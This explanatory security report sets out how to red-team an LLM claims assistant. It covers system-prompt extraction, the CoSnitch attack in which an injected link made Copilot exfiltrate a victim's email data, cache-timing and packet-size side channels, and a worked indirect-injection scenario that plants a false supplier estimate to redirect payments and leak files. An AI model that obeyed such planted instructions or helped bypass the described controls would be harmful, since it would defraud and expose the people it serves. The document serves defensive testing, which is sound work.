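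An attacker can also identify a model from its encrypted traffic. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, ran ten open models on their own server and recorded 60,000 encrypted conversations. A classifier that used only the size, timing and direction of the packets recognised the model 97.7% of the time, averaged over the ten models, compared with 10% for guessing. But the classifier had trained on traffic from all ten models and only had to choose among them, while a real attacker would face more possible models and servers with changing loads.

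Unneeded outputs are easy to overlook because they often don't appear on the user's screen. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that more than half of the services they tested returned the server's processing time, often in an undocumented field. Most customers don't need that number, but it helps an attacker carry out the timing attack described below.

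### How testers know that a recovered system prompt is real

Zheng and colleagues built an agent that tries to get models to reveal their system prompts. It chooses from 28 ways of asking, half of them single messages and half longer conversations, and favours those that have worked on the same model. The researchers report success on all 41 models in January 2026, and one direct request was enough for 33 of them.

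The 100% success rate greatly overstates what the agent extracted, because the researchers counted an extraction as successful if repeated attempts gave similar answers, whether or not those answers matched a real system prompt. Only one model, xAI's Grok, produced what looked like the actual text. The agent recovered specific rules from 29% of the models, and from 68% it got little more than the model's identity and general principles such as being helpful and avoiding harm.

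A model can also give the same wrong answer every time. Six of the models that named the wrong developer never named the right one, however the agent asked. The researchers reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, and some models may have had no system prompt when accessed this way. A model without one could still describe the general principles it learned in training.

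The comparisons with known prompts are better evidence. They use cosine similarity between embeddings, the same measure that many document searches use.

| Target | Source of the real prompt | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| A component of Anthropic's Claude Code | Code extracted from the published software | 0.94 |
| xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast | xAI's own publication | 0.89 |
| Google's Gemini CLI | Public source code | 0.87 |
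| OpenAI's Codex CLI | Public source code | 0.67 |

These scores show that the agent often recovered much of the meaning. They don't show whether it got a particular tool name or payment limit right, which may be what the attacker needs. In tests with known prompts, the agreement between attempts correlated closely with the true similarity (0.94). This supports using agreement as a guide, but only where there is a prompt to find.

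The earlier paper *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2023) compared the wording itself. Its attack recovered between 42% and 74% of prompts exactly, and between 68% and 95% at least approximately, from seven open models with 7 to 33 billion parameters. The paper also estimates the probability that each extraction succeeded, so an attacker knows which results to trust. The models it tested are now several generations old.

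The insurer's red team has an easier job because it can read the real prompt. It can list the facts in the prompt that an attacker would want and count how many the model reveals. It can also add a long random string to the prompt in a test copy. If the string appears in an answer, the model must have copied it from the prompt rather than invented it.

An outsider can check a recovered prompt only indirectly, for example by asking again in fresh conversations with different wording, or by testing whether the application behaves as the prompt predicts. If the prompt forbids promising money but the assistant readily promises it, the rule may be invented, or the model may not follow it reliably.

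Telling the model to keep its prompt secret does little to protect it. Zheng and colleagues gave four models known prompts and measured how much of them the agent recovered. The average similarity between the recovered and original prompts was 0.72 without protection and 0.68 with a simple instruction not to reveal the prompt. For Claude Opus 4.5, similarity rose slightly with the instruction. A detailed description of the known extraction methods lowered the average to 0.59, which is still too high for a developer to rely on secrecy.

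### Whether a leaked system prompt is a vulnerability

Developers have two reasons to care about a leaked system prompt. MITRE points out that the prompt can be valuable intellectual property. Zheng and colleagues regard extracting it as the reconnaissance stage of a longer attack. If the prompt allows detailed answers in an educational setting, for example, an attacker who has read it can pretend to be a teacher.

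But xAI published Grok's system prompt, so a company can decide that its prompt doesn't need to be secret. Most of the insurer's prompt would also be harmless to publish. For example, a competitor or fraudster gains little from reading that the assistant must cite the policy clause.

A leak is a vulnerability in its own right if the prompt contains a secret, such as a password, an API key, or a business rule that works only while outsiders don't know it. One such rule is the amount below which nobody checks an invoice. The insurer should move passwords and keys out of the prompt, because ordinary code can use them without the model seeing them.

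Using a system prompt in place of access control is the more serious problem. Suppose the insurer's search can open every claim, and the only restriction is a sentence in the system prompt instructing the assistant to show handlers only claims from their own region. A handler could learn about the missing check from a leaked prompt, but she could also find it by asking for another region's claims, so hiding the prompt better would not fix the weakness. The insurer has to check her access rights in the program code before any passage reaches the model.

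A red team can therefore give its testers the full system prompt at the start and see what they can do with it. If it doesn't help them reach any data or action that should be off limits, leaking the prompt would be a minor finding. This also saves the time needed to extract the prompt, although the team may still want to measure how hard extraction is for an outsider.

### CoSnitch and the undocumented setting

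An assistant sometimes gives an attacker useful information while explaining why an attack won't work. *CoSnitch* (2026), from the security company Varonis, describes how the company's researchers found a flaw in Microsoft Copilot Personal, a different product from the Microsoft 365 Copilot that Zenity attacked in 2024.

The researchers wanted a link that would open Copilot and run a prompt without the user pressing Enter. They asked Copilot how to do this, and it answered that prompts don't run on their own. They responded to each refusal with technical questions about web addresses and what happens when a page loads with text already in the input box. In one answer, Copilot named an undocumented setting that could be added to the link, and listed the protections that had supposedly disabled it. The researchers built the link, and the prompt ran as soon as the page opened.

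Copilot's answer was right about the setting but wrong about the protections, so the researchers had to try the attack to learn that it worked. Varonis presents the answer as Copilot exposing its own internals, but the answer also covered the setting's history, so the model may have learned about the setting from text written by people. An attacker benefits either way, and a red team should test the model's claims before reporting or dismissing them.

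The setting mattered because a victim who clicked the link was already signed in. The attacker's prompt therefore ran with the victim's access to connected services such as Gmail, Google Drive and a calendar. In the prompt, the attacker told Copilot to find sensitive information, put it into a web address on the attacker's server and open that address to summarise the page. The server then recorded the data as part of an ordinary page request. In one test, Copilot retrieved an email containing a password. The prompt kept running even if the victim closed the tab immediately.

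The researchers also poisoned Copilot's memory with a hidden instruction in a web page, but that attack worked only if the victim asked for a summary of the page.

Varonis told Microsoft about the flaws in December 2025, and Microsoft released patches on 18 August 2026. Varonis, which sells data security products, saw no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside its tests. The conversation with Copilot was reconnaissance, but the theft fits LLM Data Leakage (AML.T0057), MITRE's category for leaks of sensitive information from training data, connected sources or other users. A tester who judged only the text of Copilot's refusals might have recorded them as passes.

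### Extracting passages from a document store

Extracting text from a connected store is simpler in principle than extracting it from a model's weights, because the search puts the exact words in the model's context and the model doesn't need to have memorised them. The attacker has to ask a question that retrieves the right passage, then get the model to repeat it instead of summarising it.

Suppose a handler wants to copy claims from a region she isn't allowed to see. She can ask about burst pipes in a particular town and request the wording of the most similar cases. She can then use names and streets from the answer as search terms in her next question. If each search returns five passages, she needs at least 200 questions to collect 1,000 different passages, and more in practice because some will be returned repeatedly. A red team can measure the attack by counting how many different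 passages it recovers in a fixed number of questions, and how many of those the tester wasn't allowed to read.

The second count matters more. If the application checks the handler's rights before the search, even a model that repeats everything will give her only files she could already open. A filter that blocks long quotations is a weaker defence, because she can ask for a translation or one detail at a time. But access checks don't help if an outsider's prompt runs in the session of someone who has access, as in CoSnitch. The developer then also has to control where the application can send data.

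### Testing whether a document is in the store

An attacker may only want to know whether the store contains a particular document. As with training data, that alone can be sensitive, for instance if the store holds fraud investigations.

The attacker can ask about details that appear only in that document, or supply the beginning and ask for the rest. He doesn't need the shadow models used in the likelihood-ratio test for training data. But the model might guess the answer, have learned it in training or find it in another document, such as a reply that quotes the letter. For comparison, he therefore needs to ask the same kinds of questions about similar letters that he knows are not in the store.

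Suppose an attacker has 1,000 letters, 10 of which are in the store, and asks ten yes-or-no questions about each. He flags a letter if the assistant gets at least nine right. If the assistant guesses at random whenever a letter is missing, it will still get at least nine right about 1.1% of the time, which gives about 11 false alarms. With twenty questions and a threshold of eighteen, the chance falls to about 0.02%, and most runs will have no false alarms. Real guesses will often be better than random, so the attacker still needs the comparison letters.

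Careless error messages can make all these questions unnecessary. If the assistant replies that one person's file is restricted but that it found nothing on another, the handler learns who has a file. The insurer can prevent this by removing documents the handler may not see before the search, so that the assistant gives the same reply in both cases.

### Response times and shared caches

An attacker can also learn about other people's prompts through a side channel, where information leaks through a system's behavior, such as its speed, rather than its answers. Many providers speed up their models with prompt caching, which stores the intermediate results of the model's calculation on a prompt for a while. If another prompt begins with the same text, the provider reuses those results and the first token of the answer arrives sooner. A fast response can therefore reveal that someone recently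 sent a prompt with the same beginning.

Gu and colleagues tested 17 providers for caching in September and October 2024. They sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters from one account, which played the victim. From another account, they then sent a prompt with the same first 95% and measured the time to the first token. They compared 250 of these measurements with 250 for entirely new prompts, and reported caching only if a difference as large as the one they measured would occur by chance less than once in 100 million tests.

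They found caching at eight providers, and at seven of these, one customer's prompt could speed up the response to another customer's prompt. The seven included OpenAI, though only for an embedding model. The chat models they tested from OpenAI and Anthropic shared a cache only within a customer's organisation, as the companies' documentation said.

This test can confirm a guessed prompt but doesn't reveal an unknown one. Gu and colleagues tried to work out prompts one token at a time and failed, because they couldn't reliably detect a single extra cached token. Each attempt also put the attacker's own guess in the cache, which spoiled later measurements. The basic test became less accurate with prompts much shorter than about 1,000 tokens.

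Guessing is easier if the attacker already knows most of the prompt, as with a form letter in which only the name and claim number may vary. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) describes an attacker who uses a language model to write candidate prompts and refines those that get fast responses. It reports that the model could recover hidden information in up to 52.5% of the prompts that contained secrets. It notes that the attack depends on the length of the shared text, the model, the hardware and how busy the system is, so this rate won't apply to every service.

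Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the providers in October 2024, and at least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations. OpenAI fixed the problem with its embedding model before the paper came out. The most complete fix is a separate cache for each user. Gu and colleagues expect this to reduce speed only slightly, because strangers rarely send prompts with the same long beginning. *Mirage* (2026) puts more weight on the drawback, since separate caches give up the benefit of shared beginnings.

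In the claims assistant, all handlers' prompts begin with the same system prompt, so separate caches would mean processing it again for each handler. If the insurer sends every request through one account, the provider can't tell the handlers apart and so can't separate their caches itself. A handler who can measure response times precisely might then test guesses about a colleague's request. The insurer's team can check this with two test accounts, using the method from the audit.

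### Packet sizes and conversation topics

An outsider who can't use the application, such as an internet provider, a government or someone on the same Wi-Fi network, may still be able to watch its traffic. Chat applications usually stream an answer, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it. Encryption hides the words but adds only a fixed amount to the size of each piece, so the observer can work out the length of each piece of text and see the time between pieces.

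According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), Weiss and colleagues used token lengths to reconstruct 27% of an assistant's responses and infer the topic of 53%. Providers responded by adding random padding to each piece of a response or sending several tokens together. *SkillWatermark* (2026) reports that these measures have made the attack ineffective.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) set the easier goal of recognising a single topic. The two Microsoft researchers had a language model write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and sent each one 100 times to 28 models. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers on the packet sizes and timings, and tested them on wordings of the target question held out of training.

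The researchers scored each classifier by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 100% if it ranks every target conversation above every unrelated one. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97%. Scores were lower for Google's Gemini and Amazon's Nova models, between 71% and 84%. Gemini sent many more tokens at a time than most models, which may have made its conversations harder to identify.

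An observer who searches for a rare topic also has to avoid false alarms. McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to one target conversation among 10,000 others. For 17 models, they estimated that an attacker could find 5% to 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms.

The test was too small to establish that. Several of the projections fall from 100% precision to 10.5% when the attacker tries to find half of the target conversations. A single false alarm among about 2,300 unrelated conversations would produce this drop, so the 100% figures probably mean no false alarms in a test of about that size. A false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 would usually go unnoticed in such a test. At that rate, an attacker who finds 20% of the target conversations would have about five wrong flags for each correct one. McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading, though they expect attackers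 with more data to do better.

The researchers told the providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while some other providers declined or didn't respond. The researchers tried three kinds of fix on GPT-4o mini, which they chose because it was vulnerable and hard to protect.

| Fix | Service | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
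| Random padding | Microsoft | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending five tokens at a time | OpenAI | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Adding fake packets | OpenAI | 98.1% | 93.3% |

For most of the other models McDonald and Bar Or tried, sending at least five tokens together removed most of the risk. Fake packets typically doubled or tripled the traffic. Padding hides the size of each token but leaves the timing and, to some extent, the total length visible. They think the remaining leak after padding is probably too small for a practical attack with current methods.

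Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) are less optimistic in *NetEcho*. They examined seven common ways of deploying an LLM application and found full defences in only one. Their attacker first poses as an ordinary customer of the victim's application and records the traffic from his own conversations. He then looks for recordings that resemble the victim's traffic and has a language model use them to write a conversation that fits the sizes and timings of that traffic. In medical and legal test applications, the attack recovered on average about 70% of the information in a conversation. Specialised applications are probably easier targets than general chatbots because their users ask about a narrower range of subjects.

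A provider's fix may also fail to protect the connection between the insurer's server and the handler's browser. If the server receives a padded answer and streams it to the browser, it has to add its own padding. Zhang and colleagues found that few companies other than the largest did so, partly because it means changing the streaming format. A simpler option is for the server to wait for the whole draft letter and send it at once, since a handler doesn't need to watch it appear word by word. An observer on that connection could then learn only the draft's total size and the time it took.

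## How is a technique in the matrix turned into a realistic scenario?

MITRE writes ATLAS entries in general terms, so its entry for indirect prompt injection covers both a fraudster's invoice and a poisoned web page. A team testing the claims assistant has to decide who the attacker is, where he starts, what he wants and what would count as success. It then links techniques into a scenario that other people can run and repeat.

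### Starting from the harm

The team first names a specific harm that the insurer would pay to avoid, such as "a supervisor approves a payment to a stranger's account" or "another customer's claim file leaves the company". "The assistant follows a hidden instruction" is too vague, because many hidden instructions would have no consequences.

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) has the team write risk scenarios as a separate step before it plans any attack. Each scenario describes a weak point and the damage that could follow. An attack specialist explains what might go wrong, security staff and data scientists judge whether it is feasible, and the system's managers and the risk department estimate how much it would harm the business. The team then concentrates on attacks that are likely to succeed or would do a lot of damage, whereas a specialist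 working alone might choose the cleverest attack.

Next, the team draws the system and marks its trust boundaries, the points where text or a request passes from a less trusted person or component to a more trusted one. In the claims assistant, a customer's email crosses a boundary when it enters the context. The model's payment request crosses another when ordinary code carries it out with the service account's rights. OWASP's *AI security testing* recommends listing every agent, tool, data source and outside input before testing, including documents returned by the search and the results of tool calls. The team should also write down which control is supposed to check each crossing. A crossing for which nobody can name a control is probably a good place to attack.

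### Choosing an attacker and filtering the matrix

Different attackers can reach different parts of this map. A customer can send email, but a person at the insurer reads the reply before it goes out. A claims handler can question the assistant as often as they like. Anyone in the claims department can edit the wiki, whose pages don't pass through the email filter.

The scenario should state the attacker's access, knowledge, skill and number of attempts. Success rates depend heavily on the attacker, as they did in Anthropic's coding tests, so a result means little if nobody knows how capable the attacker was. The Japan AI Safety Institute sorts attackers by whether they come in over the internet, from an office or development site, or from inside a data centre. It usually assumes that an internet attacker knows nothing about the system's internals, unless the attacker is an insider posing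 as an outsider.

Once the team has chosen the attacker, it can filter the matrix. ATLAS's platform tags barely shorten the list for the claims assistant, so most of the filtering depends on the architecture. If the insurer rents its model and the assistant keeps no memory between cases, the team can drop memory poisoning and attacks on the insurer's own training data. If the attacker has only an email address, the team can also drop techniques that begin inside the network, such as Modify AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0081), in which an attacker changes the agent's settings files. The team would save that technique for a scenario about a dishonest administrator.

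Maturity works better for ranking techniques than for excluding them. If the team kept only techniques that MITRE labels Realized, it would lose indirect injection, tool invocation and the main retrieval techniques, and could not build an attack through a planted document. But when two techniques would bring the attacker equally close to the harm, it makes sense to try the one with more evidence first.

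### Linking the techniques

Each technique in the chain has to produce something that the next one needs. The chain is easiest to work out backwards. For a false payment, an entry with the attacker's account number has to reach the payment queue. The model has to request that payment, which means the false number has to be in its context. For the number to get there, a search has to return a document that contains it. The attacker must have got that document into the store and must have had a reason to think the assistant would search there.

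The Japan AI Safety Institute suggests checking three stages of such a chain: whether the attacker's text can get through the input checks or into a document the model reads, whether the model then produces harmful output, and whether that output gets through the later checks and does damage. A chain that stops after the second stage tests only the model.

ATLAS case studies are useful templates because MITRE records how each step leads to the next. In AML.CS0039, researchers submitted a support ticket containing a prompt through a company's public help portal, which ran on Atlassian's Jira software. When a support engineer used an AI assistant to work on the ticket, the assistant collected details of other tickets and posted them in a reply that the researchers could read. At the insurer, too, an outsider can submit a request, an employee uses the assistant to process it, and a reply goes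 back to the outsider. The team could adapt the case study by replacing the ticket with a claim.

A realistic attacker also uses ordinary intrusion methods when these are easier. The fraudster might impersonate a plumber, which is AML.T0073 in ATLAS and T1656 in ATT&CK. He might phish a handler's password (AML.T0052, T1566) or use a stolen browser cookie to enter the application as her (AML.T0091.001, T1550.004). Listing both identifiers helps the insurer's security staff, who may already sort their alerts by ATT&CK technique. Including these methods also makes the scenario more realistic, because an attacker who could get a handler's account with one phishing email has little reason to spend a month poisoning the document store to read claims that she can open.

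### Fixing success, test data and stopping rules

Before the attack, the team writes a success condition that anyone can check. For the payment, this could be an entry in the queue with a particular account number. The Japan AI Safety Institute asks teams to decide in advance whether they need to show that an attack is possible, collect evidence that it would probably work, or carry it out. At the insurer, the team can carry out everything up to the supervisor's approval and block the transfer.

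The team can prove a leak without exposing real data by creating fictional customers and putting a different random string in each of their files. If one of these strings turns up on the team's own outside server, the assistant has sent out the file that contained it. The bank account in the planted document should belong to the insurer.

Planted documents need particular care in a live system because real staff may retrieve them. If the team used a real plumber's name, a handler working on a real claim could receive the false account number. The team should instead invent a supplier and give it an entry in the supplier list and a normal history of estimates, so that the planted document competes with other records for the same supplier during retrieval.

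The stopping rules specify who can halt the exercise and when. The insurer might halt it if a real customer's data appears in any test result, if a planted passage reaches a real claim, or if the assistant becomes too slow for handlers to work. The Japan AI Safety Institute also wants a plan for responding to a genuine attack during the exercise, since security staff might otherwise assume the red team caused it.

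The plan must also cover clean-up. Deleting the planted file may leave copies behind, so OWASP recommends checking that the document is also gone from the search index and any cache. If an application learns from its users' conversations, the team may be unable to restore it fully, and should agree with the system's managers before the test on how to handle this. Some scenarios will be too legally or ethically risky to run, but the Japanese guide still recommends including the serious ones in the final report.

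### A full scenario for the claims assistant

The attacker in this example is a customer with a small water-damage claim. He can email the claims department and has a copy of a similar model to practise on, but no account at the insurer and no inside help. He allows himself six emails over a month. He wants a payment meant for a plumber to go to his own bank account, and he would also like other customers' files.

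The team invents a supplier, Harrow Lane Plumbing. It adds the firm's correct account number to the supplier list and several old estimates to the past claims. It also creates ten fictional claims with marked strings in a region that the handler can't open. The customer's policy and claim are fictional too. The exercise runs on the live application so that the handlers and the supervisor work as usual. The software that sends payments to the bank rejects any payment to Harrow Lane.

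Steps 1 to 8 are the same for both goals. Steps 9a and 10a lead to the payment, and 9b and 10b to the leak.

| Step | Technique | Precondition | Evidence of success | Expected control | Expected alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the insurer's job adverts and press releases | AML.T0095 (ATT&CK T1593) | Public pages mention the assistant | A page that describes it | Leave technical details out of adverts | None |
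| 2. Email harmless questions about repairs and see what the replies draw on | AML.T0047, AML.T0064 | A handler sends the assistant's drafts | A reply repeats a phrase found only in an old Harrow Lane estimate | Keep other customers' files out of replies | None for one question |
| 3. Ask which document each figure came from | AML.T0069.000 | The model can repeat the labels around search results | A label in the reply matches the application's code | Remove internal labels from drafts | The output filter logs the label |
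| 4. Write a passage about Harrow Lane's bank details with an instruction, and practise on a similar model | AML.T0065, AML.T0066 | The attacker can rent or download one | It works repeatedly on the copy | None, since this happens elsewhere | None |
| 5. Send it as hidden text in a false Harrow Lane estimate | AML.T0068, AML.T0073 (T1656), AML.T0093 | The department accepts attachments from anyone | The file is in the customer's claim | Strip invisible text from attachments | The scanner reports hidden text |
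| 6. Wait until the claim closes and the estimate joins the past claims | AML.T0070 | The application adds outsiders' files without review | A search of the store finds the passage | Quarantine outsiders' files that contain bank details | A known supplier appears with a new account number |
| 7. A handler asks the assistant to pay Harrow Lane on another claim, and the search returns the estimate | AML.T0071 | The passage outranks enough genuine ones | The context log contains the passage | Take bank details only from the supplier list | The log shows an outside source for bank details |
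| 8. The model follows the instruction | AML.T0051.001, AML.T0067.000 | The input checks miss it | The answer gives the false number and cites the supplier list for it | Injection classifier; program code that lists the real sources | The classifier reports an injection |
| 9a. The model requests the payment | AML.T0053 | The payment tool works while outside text is in the context | The queue entry has the false number | Payment code compares the number with the supplier list | The fraud team receives the mismatch |
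| 10a. The supervisor approves it | AML.T0048.000 | Her screen relies on the assistant's summary | An approval in her name; the bank software then rejects it | The screen shows both account numbers | The supervisor reports the entry |
| 9b. The model collects text from the marked claims | AML.T0085.000 | The search uses the service account's rights | A marked string is in the context | Check the handler's rights for every passage | The application logs a refused file |
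| 10b. The model puts the string in the address of an image | AML.T0077 | The browser loads images from outside servers | The string is in the team's server log | Block images from outside servers | The browser reports a blocked image |

All three families appear in the chain. The attacker probes the application in steps 2 and 3, interferes with retrieval in steps 4 to 7 and manipulates the model with a prompt in step 8. He never interacts with the model directly. A person at the insurer reads each reply before sending it, which limits the attacker's probing and gives the insurer a chance to notice it.

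In a real attack, the fraudster would have to wait for a claim involving the plumber. The team saves time by filing that claim itself, with an invoice that is payable by the insurer directly to Harrow Lane but has no account number. The team doesn't tell the handler about the test and lets her word her own request, because if it dictated the wording, it could make sure that the planted passage matched.

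The scenario should include known ways around a control as variations. Suppose the insurer disables the payment tool whenever outside text has just entered the context. In case study AML.CS0038, a researcher got around a similar restriction in Google's Gemini with an email containing an instruction to wait for the user's next request before using a tool. MITRE calls this Delay Execution of LLM Instructions (AML.T0094). The team should repeat step 9a with a delayed instruction, in case the block lasts only one exchange.

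The same applies to outside images. Google's earlier chatbot, Bard, loaded images only from approved addresses, which included Google's own domains. A researcher set up a small program on one of these domains and used it to collect a user's conversation (AML.CS0029). If the insurer allows images from a large cloud provider where anyone can rent space, the team should put its server there.

Before the attack, the team should check that the controls work under normal conditions. Otherwise, as OWASP points out, nobody can tell whether a control failed under attack or never worked. Here, an employee could test the payment check by manually entering a payment with the wrong account number. If the fraud team receives no alert, the check is broken, and the insurer needs to fix it whether or not it uses AI.

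### What makes a scenario unrealistic

Testers often take a shortcut by giving the attacker access that no outsider has. They can paste the planted passage straight into the model's context and report how often the model obeys it, but this skips the email scanner, the search and the genuine documents. OWASP advises testers to plant text through a route the attacker could use, such as a wiki edit or a ticket comment, and to let the application process it normally. Testers should first confirm that a search returns the passage, then test whether the model acts on it.

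Pasting a planted passage into the prompt, instead of letting the application retrieve it, can change the result a great deal. Suppose a search returns the passage in 3 of 10 realistic requests, and the model follows the passage's instruction in 2 of 10 cases when it is returned. If these chances are independent, the attack works 6% of the time. A tester who pasted in the passage would report 20% and would miss any weakness in how the application stores or labels documents.

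Even so, direct access is right for testing one part of the system. OWASP recommends bypassing the model and sending false requests to the code that checks tool calls. If the insurer's payment code accepts a wrong account number from a tester, it will accept one from a manipulated model too. The team can also query the search index as two different users to see whether each gets only her own files. These tests show whether a control exists, but not whether an outsider could reach it.

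A toy document store causes a different distortion. If a store holds 20 passages and each search returns 5, a passage chosen at random comes up in a quarter of searches. In a store of 50,000, it comes up in one search out of 10,000. A good planted passage will do much better than chance in both, but it will face far more competition in the larger store. OWASP also suggests planting passages that don't rank first, because rerankers can bring up unexpected results.

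A small store is still useful while testers work on the wording, because they can quickly see why an attempt failed. It may also be the only lawful option if the real files contain medical details. In that case, the insurer could build a full-sized store of fictional claims with the same mix of lengths, subjects and near-duplicates. Zenity's tiny customer-service file in Copilot Studio was enough to prove a leak, but testers could not have used it to measure how well a planted document competes with thousands of others.

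Testers sometimes switch safeguards off, or accidentally bypass them by attacking the model through its own interface. OWASP wants tests to go through the application with the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and filters as in production. The Japan AI Safety Institute is more permissive. Because an exercise can overwhelm security staff, it lets teams request temporary changes to monitoring and fewer alerts, but requires them to restore everything afterwards.

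That permission doesn't suit the insurer's scenario, which is partly a test of the alerts. The team could keep the alerts on and tell one senior person in the security department which ones to expect. But if the injection classifier blocks step 8 every time, the team learns nothing about the payment check behind it, so a second run without the classifier is worthwhile. It would show what happens if someone finds a wording that gets through. The team would need to report the two results separately.

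The human approver is easy to leave out because involving her takes time. Some test scripts approve every action automatically, which treats every proposed payment as a completed one. The opposite mistake is to use a supervisor who knows about the exercise and therefore reads each entry with unusual care. The approver should see the false payment on her usual screen, among a normal day's entries. OWASP also suggests testing whether urgent wording, confusing information or fatigue gets an action approved. MITRE includes fatigue under Spamming AI System with Chaff Data (AML.T0046, Feasible), in which an attacker floods reviewers with minor actions that need their attention.

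A team can leave out the supervisor if it is testing only whether the false entry reaches the queue, but it should then describe the result as a proposed payment. Leaving her out is also realistic for any action the application performs without approval, such as loading an image in the browser.

The attack has to suit the application as well. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) gives the example of a bank's chatbot. If testers send it prompts unrelated to banking, the success rate can be misleading, and comparing that rate with another application's is even more so. The claims assistant, for example, might refuse a thousand requests for malware and still accept an ordinary-looking plumber's estimate.

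### Two published procedures

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), published on 20 October, divides an exercise into eight phases. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described each phase when a draft was released for public comment in July. The Japanese guide, whose current version dates from March 2025, has 15 steps grouped into three processes. The two guides share much of their content, but the order of each reflects a different idea of what an exercise is.

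| OWASP's manual | Japan AI Safety Institute's guide |
|---|---|
| 1. Planning and scoping | Steps 1–5: approval, budget, plan, test environment, and whom to call if something goes wrong |
| 2. Reconnaissance | Part of step 3: collect diagrams and settings from the system's managers |
| 3. Attack surface mapping | Steps 3, 6 and 7: map the system, then write risk scenarios and attack scenarios |
| 4. Exploitation | Step 8: carry out the attacks |
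| 5. Persistence and escalation | No separate step |
| 6. Impact assessment | Step 6 before the attack and step 11 after it |
| 7. Evaluation and reporting | Steps 9 and 11–13: records, analysis and two reports |
| 8. Remediation | Steps 10, 14 and 15: restore defences, make improvements and check them |

OWASP's manual follows the steps of an attack. In the reconnaissance phase, testers learn about the target from outside, for example by inferring the model family from the way the target refuses unsafe requests. The Japanese guide is organised more like a company project, in which testers ask the system's managers for diagrams, system prompts and details of the defences. Testing from outside shows how much an outsider could find out, while asking the managers leaves more time for the attack and is the better choice if the insurer already assumes that its system prompt will leak.

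The two also differ on when testers should consider damage. In OWASP's manual, testers assess the impact after a successful attack, including what data they exposed and how far the effects could spread. The Japanese guide has them estimate the damage first and use the estimate to choose the attacks. Estimating first can keep a team from spending its time on attacks with little impact, but the team may overlook damage it didn't foresee. The Japanese guide allows for this by letting testers change scenarios or add new ones as they learn more.

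The guide splits the attack into three parts. Testers first try many known kinds of prompt, one at a time, to see which work. They check the apparent successes by hand, because automatic tools report many that aren't real. Next they decide what output would harm the rest of the system and write a prompt to produce it. Finally, they attack the whole application. This is efficient, since one way of overriding the system prompt may serve several scenarios. But testers who discard a prompt because it failed on its own may miss one that would have worked inside a retrieved document.

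OWASP's separate phase for persistence is an advantage when testing agents. Testers check whether an attack can outlast a single conversation, such as by corrupting an agent's memory or tools, and whether the attacker can go on to restricted actions. The Japanese guide allows for contaminated internal documents in its attack procedures, but has no step that requires a team to return later and check what remains. The insurer's scenario depends on such a delay, because the estimate has no effect until its claim has closed.

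The Japanese guide also covers more kinds of harm. Its risk scenarios must cover toxic output, misinformation, fairness and privacy as well as security, so a team that follows it for the insurer would also check whether the assistant assesses similar claims differently for different groups of customers. For the attack in the table, it would probably be most useful to combine the Japanese guide's early work on harm and stopping rules with the reconnaissance and persistence phases from OWASP's manual.

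NeuralTrust reports that, after the exercise, OWASP's draft had testers pair each confirmed attack with a way to detect it and add successful attacks to the developers' automatic tests. The insurer can use the "expected alert" column as a starting point for detection. If the estimate reached the store without an alert, the security staff would know which event to look for.

### Steps that several attacks share

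A single scenario follows one path through the system, but a team that maps several scenarios can see where the paths meet. MITRE (2026) did this with four attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act on a user's computer and accounts without continuous human oversight. Security researchers had found or demonstrated all four attacks within about ten days.

| Date in 2026 | Where the attack starts | What the attacker can gain |
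|---|---|---|
| 25 January | A control panel left open to the internet | Passwords for connected services, and full control inside the agent's container |
| 26 January | An add-on, or "skill", with a hidden prompt in a public registry | The ability to run any code on the user's system |
| 1 February | A link to a malicious web page | Commands on the user's computer, outside the agent's sandbox |
| 3 February | A web page whose hidden instructions imitate the model's control markers | Lasting remote control through the agent's future system prompts |

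These attacks start in different places, so a defender who read them one by one might fix four separate faults. MITRE mapped them to ATLAS and drew them as one graph, which showed the techniques that recurred: direct and indirect prompt injection, the agent's use of its tools, and changes to the agent's configuration. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) calls such techniques chokepoints that adversaries rely on. The investigation also added seven techniques to the catalogue.

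The configuration matters because other defences depend on it. In the attack of 1 February, when the user clicked a link, a web page could connect to the agent's local control service and change its settings. The attacker could then turn off the requirement for the user to confirm actions, leave the sandbox and run commands on the computer itself. A team that tested only the confirmation screen would have found that it worked, and missed that an attacker could turn it off.

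Shared steps are good places to test because one result is relevant to several scenarios. They are a less reliable guide to what attackers will do most often. MITRE suggests using a technique's maturity as a rough substitute for its real-world likelihood, but the label records the kind of evidence for the technique, and here that evidence came from researchers. Four attacks on one product are also a small sample, and researchers who had just seen one prompt injection succeed may well have looked for another.

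An attack may also not need a common technique. In MITRE's summary, the attack of 1 February needs no prompt injection, so even a perfect injection filter would not have stopped it. For injection, MITRE recommended guardrails and limits on tool use when untrusted data is present. But it had no mitigation for some of the steps, including changes to the agent's configuration, which it had named as a common technique and for which it listed the mitigation as still under investigation.

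The insurer can draw the same kind of graph for its own system. The table compares four controls against the two branches of the worked scenario and two simpler payment frauds.

| Control | Planted estimate leads to a payment | Hidden instruction in an invoice leads to a payment | Invoice with a changed account number and no instruction | Planted estimate leads to a leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | May stop it | May stop it | No effect | May stop it |
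| Payment code checks the supplier list | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it | No effect |
| Access check on every passage | No effect | No effect | No effect | Protects files the handler can't open |
| Block on outside images | No effect | No effect | No effect | Stops this route |

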